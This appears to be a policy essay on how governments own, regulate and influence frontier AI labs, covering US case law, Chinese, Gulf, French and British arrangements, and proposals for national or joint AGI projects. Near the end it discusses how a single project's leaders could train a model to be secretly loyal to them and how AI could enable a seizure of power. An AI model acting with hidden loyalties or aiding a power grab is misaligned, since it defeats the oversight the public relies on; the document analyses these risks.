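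*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites multiple accounts that US Central Command used Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, to identify targets during the Iran war. Suppose a model used this way mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, and an American soldier is injured as a result. The soldier generally can't sue the government over an injury in the course of service, but might sue the lab for selling a defective product. The lab would answer that an officer decided to fire. That is a good argument if the officer had reason to doubt the model, but a weaker one if the model's error was hidden. After *Hencely*, the lab can't win just because the injury happened in a war. It would have a better defense if the model was custom-built and the military had specified the behavior that caused the harm.

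*Hencely* also confirms that states can regulate federal contractors like any other company unless Congress says otherwise. California can therefore enforce SB 53, its safety law for frontier developers, against a lab that supplies the Pentagon, but ordinarily not against a federal agency. If the federal government took over OpenAI and ran it as an agency, users would gain constitutional rights against it, but California would probably lose the power to make it follow a safety framework.

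### Could the government let labs regulate each other?

Lawmakers may want to let labs write the rules for frontier models, because labs know more about the models than most officials do. But the Constitution limits how far Congress can give private companies the power to make rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

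The freight railroads relied on *Carter Coal* when they challenged Amtrak's punctuality standards. The D.C. Circuit first agreed with them, assuming that Amtrak was private. After the Supreme Court rejected that assumption, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the law again in 2016, finding that Amtrak had a financial interest in regulating companies that compete with it for track. It also objected to how the law provided for appointing an arbitrator to settle disputes. *Separation of Powers Recent Case* examines that ruling. In 2018 the court removed the arbitrator's role and let the standards stand, because a federal agency could then block Amtrak's proposals.

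A private body can help a regulator as long as the regulator makes the final decisions. The Supreme Court applied that rule in June 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company does the calculations and the Federal Communications Commission approves them.

The White House Accord raises no such problem, because each company sets standards only for itself. Congress would create that problem if it made the Accord law and let the six signers write binding standards for every competitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor that could stop a lab's work under a contract the lab had signed. If a statute forced other labs to obey it, a federal agency would need the power to overrule the supervisor.

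The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, citing Amazon's role in alerting officials to the weakness in Fable 5. Amazon only provided information, and the Commerce Department made the decision, so the government did not delegate any power to Amazon. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic, hosts its models and develops models of its own. A law that let cloud companies decide which labs' models were safe enough to run would give regulatory power to businesses with an interest in the outcome.

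### Executives with government posts

Some leaders of AI companies already hold public positions. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. In March 2026 President Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to his council of science and technology advisers. The administration's AI task force has since sought the council's advice on controlling models, so some members are advising on controls that could apply to their own companies' models.

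The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or an outside employer's. The matter can be a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy. So advice on a rule for a handful of frontier labs might count, while advice on AI and the economy wouldn't.

The law also covers special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year. This group includes reserve officers on short training duty and many members of advisory committees. Committee members may work on matters affecting their employer's whole industry, but this exemption doesn't cover shares they own. An executive with a large shareholding would have to stay out of such a matter or obtain a waiver. The waiver requirement is a fairly weak safeguard because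 the officials who grant waivers work for the same administration that wanted the executive's advice.

In early 2025 Elon Musk served as a special government employee, a temporary position, while he also ran xAI and SpaceX. He was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort. A group of states sued, arguing that he was using the powers of a senior official without the Senate's approval. An adviser who only makes recommendations doesn't need that approval, so the dispute depended on whether Musk was actually giving orders. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the case against him to go forward.

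An executive's government role does not make the company a state actor. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), about a Michigan city manager who blocked a critic on Facebook, the Supreme Court held that an official's online activity counts as the state's only if the official had authority to speak for the state and claimed to be using it. By the same reasoning, Bosworth acts for the government when he advises the Army in uniform and for Meta when he approves a product. Zuckerberg's seat on an advisory council gives him no government authority over what Americans may post, so Meta can still remove their posts as a private company.

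## How other countries tie labs to the state

American judges deciding whether a company acted for the state ask who made the decision. That question matters much less in China, where most leading labs are private but officials can instruct them just as they can state-owned companies, and courts don't enforce the constitution against the government. Saudi Arabia fully owns its main AI company, and Abu Dhabi comes close. France supports a private lab by buying from it, while Britain mainly tests foreign companies' models.

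### China's small stakes

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, gave the Chinese state very few shares. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that the company raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion, and that roughly 20 billion came from Liang Wenfeng. Most other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. These investors have no vote and can't sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not immediately verify.

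The one exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* reports that it invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, that is a 0.25 percent stake, far too small to outvote the other shareholders. But a direct shareholder in a Chinese company can ordinarily read board resolutions and ask to inspect the accounts, so the fund gets access to information about DeepSeek that the larger investors in Liang's partnership may lack. It is unclear whether the state-backed institutions that joined in October got the same terms.

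Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai, has more state investors, and its founders have less control. Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* lists 500 million yuan from a Zhuhai state company, 300 million from Chengdu's high-tech zone and 200 million from a Beijing fund, all in early 2025. DIGITIMES also names two Hangzhou investors. Chengdu wanted Sichuan's first major AI model in return, which suggests that cities invest more to attract the industry than to supervise it.

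Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) reports that the founders and their allies, who have agreed to vote together, held 29.84 percent of the shares in July. A sale of new shares that month was due to reduce this to 28.58 percent. Other shareholders could therefore outvote the founders if enough of them voted together, whereas DeepSeek's investors can't outvote Liang.

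### Which Chinese controls reach which lab

The evidence of state control over Chinese AI companies is stronger for some labs and some kinds of control than for others. Writers often assume instead that every lab is subject to every control the state has used on a technology company.

| Control | Where there is evidence | Where it is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party unit inside the company | The legal duty covers all companies | That a unit affects research or releases at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu |
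| State investment funds | DeepSeek, Zhipu | Moonshot |
| Special management share | Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu |
| Registration of public chatbots | All three labs | |
| Registration of technology exports | DeepSeek, MiniMax | Moonshot, Zhipu |
| Approval for foreign travel | DeepSeek, Alibaba (unnamed sources) | Moonshot, Zhipu |

China's company law requires companies to let Party members organize, and Party rules call for a unit in any company with at least three. The Party committee takes part in major decisions at state-owned companies, but at a private company its formal job is to see that the company follows the law and Party policy. A private company's committee has no formal power to choose the chief executive or veto a model.

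China's version of a golden share is called a special management share. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba develop leading models, but the shares were in businesses that carry news and video, where the state's main interest is censorship. No such share is known at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

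Registration gives officials more control. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, so the internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market there. The technical standard calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, many of them political, and a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. The assessment requirement doesn't cover models a lab uses only for its own research.

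The limits on travel are less formal. In March 2025 reports emerged that DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* does not establish whether the company or the state imposed this, but adds that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026 government agencies were requiring some AI specialists at private companies to get approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the line between company policy and government guidance as blurred. If an American government seized a lab, its researchers could leave for foreign competitors, a problem that travel limits like these would partly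 solve.

Liang's voting control may not protect him in a serious conflict with the government. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech, officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Ma gave up control in 2023. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or after a major accident or a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licensing and control over computing power.

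The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the military. US officials disagree, at least about Zhipu. The Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping modernize China's armed forces. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes an annex to Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force.

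### Beijing's controls on models going abroad

China sorts technology exports into three groups, as the commerce ministry explains in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. Companies can't export prohibited technologies, need a license for restricted ones, and can export the rest if they register the contract. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the prohibited and restricted groups.

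China's proposed rules would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents built for defense or critical infrastructure, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Licensing would depend on a model's size and performance. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists the thresholds as $10^{26}$ training operations, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or a global top-ten place in certain assessments. The draft doesn't specify which assessments count, so a lab might not know whether it needs a license. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

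China defines an export more narrowly than the US did in its order on Fable 5, which covered remote use. The Chinese ministry says its rules cover moving the technology abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. A Chinese lab can therefore keep its foreign customers while the government controls who gets the model itself. It is less clear whether the rules apply when a lab trains or runs a model on a foreign company's servers abroad, and researchers at major labs have asked for guidance.

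A separate registration duty took effect on the day of the proposal and covers licenses for overseas use, transfers of ownership, and deals that give a foreigner control of the technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first labs known to have completed it, and MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Both registered for the open release of weights as well as for paid licenses, which suggests that officials expect to be told about a model before its weights are public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, but does not appear to have announced a registration.

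In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best models, partly out of concern about Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The October draft rules are much looser and offer automatic licenses for open releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

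Beijing has been stricter about sales of companies to foreign buyers. Rules in force since June 2026 let it review transfers of money, technology and staff abroad, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). Beijing also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. A lab's owners can't count on escaping Chinese control by moving it abroad.

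### The Gulf states as owners

The Public Investment Fund, a Saudi state fund, launched Humain in May 2025 and owns it. Humain builds data centers and develops Arabic language models, but it doesn't compete with the best American or Chinese labs. Its legal position is the simplest of any company in this section because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman leads the government and chairs both the fund and the company.

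Abu Dhabi's arrangement is more mixed. Its main AI company, G42, has private shareholders as well as Mubadala, a state fund. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a board seat. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. He also chairs MGX, the investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. A G42 decision may therefore be a state decision even if the state doesn't hold a majority of the shares.

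Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still need US approval to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested. US officials can therefore limit how much computing power the two companies have, even though the Gulf governments can dismiss the companies' managers at will.

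### What Gulf money buys in American labs

MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before its merger with SpaceX, which converted the stake into SpaceX shares. The merger valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, making Humain's investment worth roughly 0.25% of it. Holders of special classes of shares control all three labs, so a Gulf fund with ordinary shares has a claim on profits but cannot remove the people who run them.

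US law encourages this separation of money from power. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the body behind the US Steel golden share, can review an investment that falls short of control only if the company has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data and the investor gets at least one of these:

- access to technical information that isn't public
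- a seat on the board, a right to attend its meetings, or a right to nominate a director
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

A frontier lab that holds health or location data on more than a million people probably qualifies as such a company, but a passive stake in it can still escape review. A filing is required when a foreign investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of that investor. No Gulf fund has close to 25 percent of the votes at a leading lab. Certain deals involving export-controlled technology also require a filing. Labs with security clearances face a stricter check, because they must disclose foreign holdings of 5 percent or more and may have to limit the holder's influence.

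These rules cover formal rights and largely don't address a lab's dependence on future investment. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei defended seeking Gulf money but warned that the implied promise of more funding could give investors "soft power." He proposed taking as much as Anthropic could get without conditions and refusing if the investors asked for more in return. Refusing is easier for a company with many other sources of money. Anthropic's stock market listing has probably reduced the danger, while OpenAI, which is still private and has larger spending commitments, remains more exposed.

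A government can also gain influence over a lab by hosting its computers. In 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American businesses, so a foreign host's control over a lab's computing power is mostly outside its scope.

### France as customer and protector

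Mistral's founders run the company with money from private investors and a smaller amount from Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of the company in September 2025 and took a seat on an advisory committee. France influences Mistral mainly by buying from it and by controlling who else may own it.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for Mistral's models. It covers the armed services and several public research bodies, and the models run on French-controlled infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't guarantee Mistral a fixed income. Because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, the ministry's engineers could retrain one that refused a military task, which the Pentagon could not do with Claude.

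The French government also has stronger powers it could use. A 2023 military planning law lets it require companies to put defense orders first, much like the US Defense Production Act. The economy ministry must also approve any investor from outside Europe who acquires more than 25 percent of the votes in an unlisted French company doing AI research, and it can refuse or set conditions. In the round that Samsung led in September 2026, all the investors together would have bought only about 14 percent, well below that threshold.

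France still relies on foreign money for computing that it describes as sovereign. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced plans in 2025 for a 1.4-gigawatt data center campus near Paris, which would give Abu Dhabi a share in that computing. India may ask for equity in return for its help. Kalash cites reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a local lab that uses publicly funded computing power.

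### Britain as tester

Britain's most important AI lab, DeepMind, has belonged to an American company since Google bought it in 2014. Under the National Security and Investment Act of 2021, buyers must now notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a British AI company. Ministers can block or unwind such deals, but the Act doesn't apply to the 2014 purchase.

In 2025, the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover work on public services and cooperation with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The memorandums aren't legally binding, and no British statute appears to require a lab to submit a model for testing.

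The institute had nonetheless tested more than 30 models by December 2025, two years after it opened. Labs cooperate partly because its staff can find weaknesses the labs have missed. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, warn other governments or publish its findings, but a lab that disagrees can release the model anyway. Britain therefore has good access to information about frontier models but very little power to act on it. That may be the best position available to a country that owns none of the leading labs.

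The table compares who has power and who pays under each arrangement.

| | DeepSeek in China | Humain in Saudi Arabia | Mistral in France | US labs in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace management | Liang, though officials could force him out | The state, as owner | Mistral's shareholders and board | The labs' owners in America |
| Who can stop a release | Liang; regulators for chatbots in China and some transfers abroad | The state, as owner | Mistral; the European Commission within the EU | The lab; sometimes the US government |
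| Who bears the losses | Liang and investors, including state funds | Mostly the state | Mostly private investors; Bpifrance for its share | The labs' shareholders |

### OpenAI for Countries

Labs also approach governments. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering to help governments build domestic data centers and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI," though its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, allows no political parties. OpenAI said it would coordinate the program with the US government.

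The Emirati project, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The UAE gets the buildings and some assurance about where its data is stored. OpenAI keeps the models, and the chips need American export licenses. Abu Dhabi could cut off the power or seize the buildings, but it would then have no supplier of models or new chips.

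Because of this dependence, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would have cut off any foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 from the model for nearly three weeks, even though the order named no foreign government as a threat. Storing data locally doesn't fully protect it, because under a 2018 US law, authorities can require American companies to hand over data they control even if it is on a server abroad. In 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval.

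Host governments also make demands of foreign companies. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give officials access to its customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain, and after American objections Britain reportedly narrowed the demand to British users. A lab that runs chatbots for a foreign health service or tax office could receive conflicting orders of this kind from its host and home governments, and its executives and most of its assets are usually in the home country.

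Kalash suggests having a third party hold what a lab's public services need. This would protect a foreign customer only if the weights were in the host country before a dispute began, since an export order could forbid sending them afterwards. Few labs would agree to put their most valuable asset where another state could seize it.

Open-weight models avoid that problem because a government can download one and keep running it. The Cairo Review argues that interventions like the Fable 5 order make Chinese open models more attractive to foreign governments. The House committee considers this trend dangerous and describes open distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence. China's October proposal weakens the case for relying on these models. Automatic licenses would let open releases continue for now, but Beijing could stop granting them. A country that had built its services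 on Chinese models would then be left with increasingly outdated versions.

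## Should frontier labs be public, joint or private

Countries without a leading lab can choose only whose models to depend on, but the United States could also change who owns and runs its labs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. By June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, was warning other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, according to Lichtenberg. The table sets out the main designs.

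| Design | Who owns the lab | Who runs it | Who is left out | How it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Possibly still its shareholders | Officials, through a joint venture with the companies | Most other countries | The leading labs merge after an alarming advance |
| Gradual state control | Its shareholders | Its managers, within growing limits | Customers and uses that officials reject | One rule or contract at a time |
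| Allied partnership | Governments and companies together | Mainly the US government | China and other adversaries | A pilot project and an advance order for chips |
| National laboratories | The public | Public managers under Congress | Private investors | OpenAI or Anthropic fails |
| Regulated private labs | Their shareholders | Their boards | Developers that refuse the rules | A law on large training runs |

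### The case for each design

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set off the current debate in 2024 with *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The government wouldn't have to own the labs, and he compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He expects companies to sell civilian products once the most dangerous period is over.

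He argues that a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide a war, and that no private company can stop China from stealing a model's weights. He also thinks regulation is too slow, because the facts may change every week and somebody will have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay the next training run. By December 2026 the labs had signed the White House Accord but had not merged.

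Supporters of gradual control think officials can get what they need without taking over the labs. The government could ask a lab to report its largest customers, and later to get approval for some of them. It could station inspectors at the lab, and later ask for a seat on the board. Each step costs far less than buying a company worth a trillion dollars, preserves competition, and is easier to reverse. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington to take more control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a lab, or a Chinese breakthrough. The weakness of this approach is that Congress may never vote on the system as a whole.

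Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading companies. It would grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model under strict testing and security.
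3. If that works, they repeat it with a larger cluster every year or two.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, so private labs join it or build smaller models.
5. The partnership shares some information with rivals such as China, and might let them inspect it, to show that it has no secret training runs.

Member countries would use the model through a central service, or licensed companies would receive the weights and sell access domestically. Belfield ranks this partnership above a national project and private labs on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and part of the case for the partnership has since weakened. Belfield expected the cost of frontier clusters to strain even the largest companies,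 but private investors announced Stargate four months later.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits because models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. They would nationalize the companies only if they fail. Congress would then oversee their research as national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers. The public would get open models with no advertising and no pressure to race. One reader objected that if the companies fail, "someone will buy the pieces" without any public money. Anthropic's successful stock market listing makes the question less urgent, though it doesn't prove that the business will last.

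The case for regulated private labs starts from the precedent that private companies make most of the electricity, steel and computers armies depend on. The government is just a customer, as *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out. Belfield describes how a stricter version of this arrangement could work for AI. A lab would submit a safety case before a large training run, protect its weights to a set standard, let auditors check how it used its chips, and get approval before releasing a high-risk model. A lab that refused could lose access to advanced chips. Officials would gain a power over releases that no American law gives them today, but they would not be responsible for building the models.

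### Is one project safer than several?

A lab in a race keeps the benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on this. In the model, a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs and $r$ is the monthly discount rate, which measures the labs' impatience. $\pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the industry's value, and $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. If one rule sets the pace for every lab, no lab can gain on another and the threshold falls to $r$. With three labs and Gan's other assumptions, the threshold is 0.083 in a race and 0.0025 under a common rule. The table shows what these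 thresholds imply for the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |

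The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took from a published scenario, so the model shows how much competition could matter if the danger is high, but not how dangerous AI is. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The rule would also nearly halt work on making models more capable, leaving it only 0.06 percent of computing power.

Gan's formula gives no reason to prefer a merger to regulation, because a single lab ($N = 1$) has the same threshold, $r$, as labs under a common rule. A merger could also be worse than the model implies, because the model has no foreign rivals and gives each lab a separate supply of computing power, whereas a merged project could combine the chips and go faster.

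Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that share a fixed pool of resources and choose between speed and safety. More firms again mean more risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. A summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes remedies short of a single project. The government could limit the number of firms and give those that remain more resources, or fund a cautious public project that encourages private rivals to slow down too. Gan's results give less reason to expect that one lab's caution would reduce the risk. If one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk stays at 57 percent.

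Rivals may sometimes restrain each other without a merger or a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face a shared disaster whenever the leader's technology gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low, but the leader pauses if it is high, because a disaster would threaten its own future profits. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last. Restraint is harder if firms can hide what they have built, since a cheater can gain a large lead before the other notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a secret national project would make restraint between the two countries harder, and inspecting several labs might do more good than merging them.

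Most of the disagreement about a single project concerns China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that an American project would alarm other countries, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a country sees coming second as an unlimited loss and so finds it rational to drop any safety measure that would slow it down.

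Aschenbrenner replies that a merged project would be far enough ahead to "spend some of our lead" on safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the AI research group Forethought, accepts that a larger lead would leave more time to pause. But China might merge its own labs in response, and American leaders who had sold the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop. A merger would also leave out everyone else's labs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programs in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome. Few of those programs could have afforded a frontier model, so the number of real rivals is much smaller.

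The Manhattan Project supports the worry that such a project would be hard to stop. The United States began it for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The comparison is imperfect, because the country was still at war with Japan and nobody expected a bomb to escape its makers' control. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making a halt easier by setting the rules in advance. The project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

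The Manhattan Project's secrecy also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on the design, and in August 1949 the Soviets tested a close copy. They still had to build reactors and make plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, so security is more important for AI. According to Belfield, no lab in 2024 could reliably keep out organized criminals, let alone a state. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought can't tell which effect would be larger.

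### Would a state be more accountable than a board?

Aschenbrenner wants "a sane chain of command" for superintelligence. In the US government, voters can remove a president, Congress controls the money, and courts can stop illegal orders. He writes that the labs' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. His argument is strong as a criticism of the labs, since the public cannot vote out OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors.

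But a secret project escapes many of the checks that make a government accountable. During World War II, most of Congress didn't know what the Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating this and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's leaders.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was meant to put atomic energy under normal civilian government. It gave a new commission a monopoly on bomb material and the plants that made it, kept nearly all weapons information secret, and created a congressional committee to oversee the commission's work. The commission still assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout was no danger to them. When some of them later developed cancer and sued, an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the government was immune. Congress apologized and set up a compensation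 fund in 1990. The commission also both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

An agency that both built frontier models and judged their safety would have the same conflict of interest. Millions of outsiders use today's models and can find their faults, which gives them one advantage over the people of Nevada. A project that kept its best models secret would remove that advantage.

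Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government project is a good idea, but proposes better checks for one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Separate teams would manage risks, measure them and audit the work. Employees who disagreed on safety could complain formally and anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve their complaints. The board would have more power than OpenAI's safety committee, which has no stated power over training. The board's independence would depend on whether the president could fire its members.

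Comsat is a model for something between a state agency and an ordinary company. Congress created it in 1962 as a private corporation to build an international satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half the shares and the public bought the rest. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors, and federal regulators oversaw its rates. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, so its public mandate did not make it slow. But AT&T, its largest shareholder and main customer, also ran undersea cables that competed with it. Amazon and Google have a similar mix of interests in Anthropic.

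The comparison with Comsat fails because Congress gave Comsat a monopoly before any private satellite network existed. To do the same in AI, Congress would have to shut out several companies that already lead the field. A simpler way to widen ownership is to let anyone in the world, including foreign governments' funds, buy shares in a lab, much as Anthropic's listing now does. One reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that this gives founders and early investors a huge reward for having made the world more dangerous. Wide ownership also brings little accountability when special shares carry most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic.

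Supporters of joint ownership often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It belongs to 25 countries, which pay according to their national income and each have one vote on its council. CERN can share control this way because its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. A frontier lab couldn't accept either condition, since the same model may both write software and find ways to break into it. Belfield therefore rejects CERN as a model, and expects the United States to make the decisions and consult its allies, who would remain free to leave.

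Intelsat, the international body that Comsat managed, is a closer precedent for such a partnership. The United States began in 1964 with about 61 percent of the votes, and its partners negotiated a much smaller American role within a decade. Allies in an AI partnership would also have bargaining power, because the best chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military support, so they might hesitate to withhold what they supply.

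### Could one project be used to seize power?

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing labs have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and each has to sell its best models to keep up, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself. Its leaders could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them, because fewer independent experts could detect it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI might be able to choose whether to give power back.

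Aschenbrenner thinks private labs are the greater danger, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that the US military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. He adds that nobody tries to make nuclear weapons safer by letting private companies have them too.

One of Aschenbrenner's own footnotes weakens that argument. He writes that a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help with a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president who controlled the only project wouldn't need officers' help either if AI systems could do their work. The refusals that have protected the country so far would then have to come from the models, and the people running the project would decide what the models refuse.

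Competition between labs can both check a government and help it. Employees of rival labs backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, which would have been much harder for people inside a single government project. But the Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI, and one lab's refusal carries less weight when the government can go to another.

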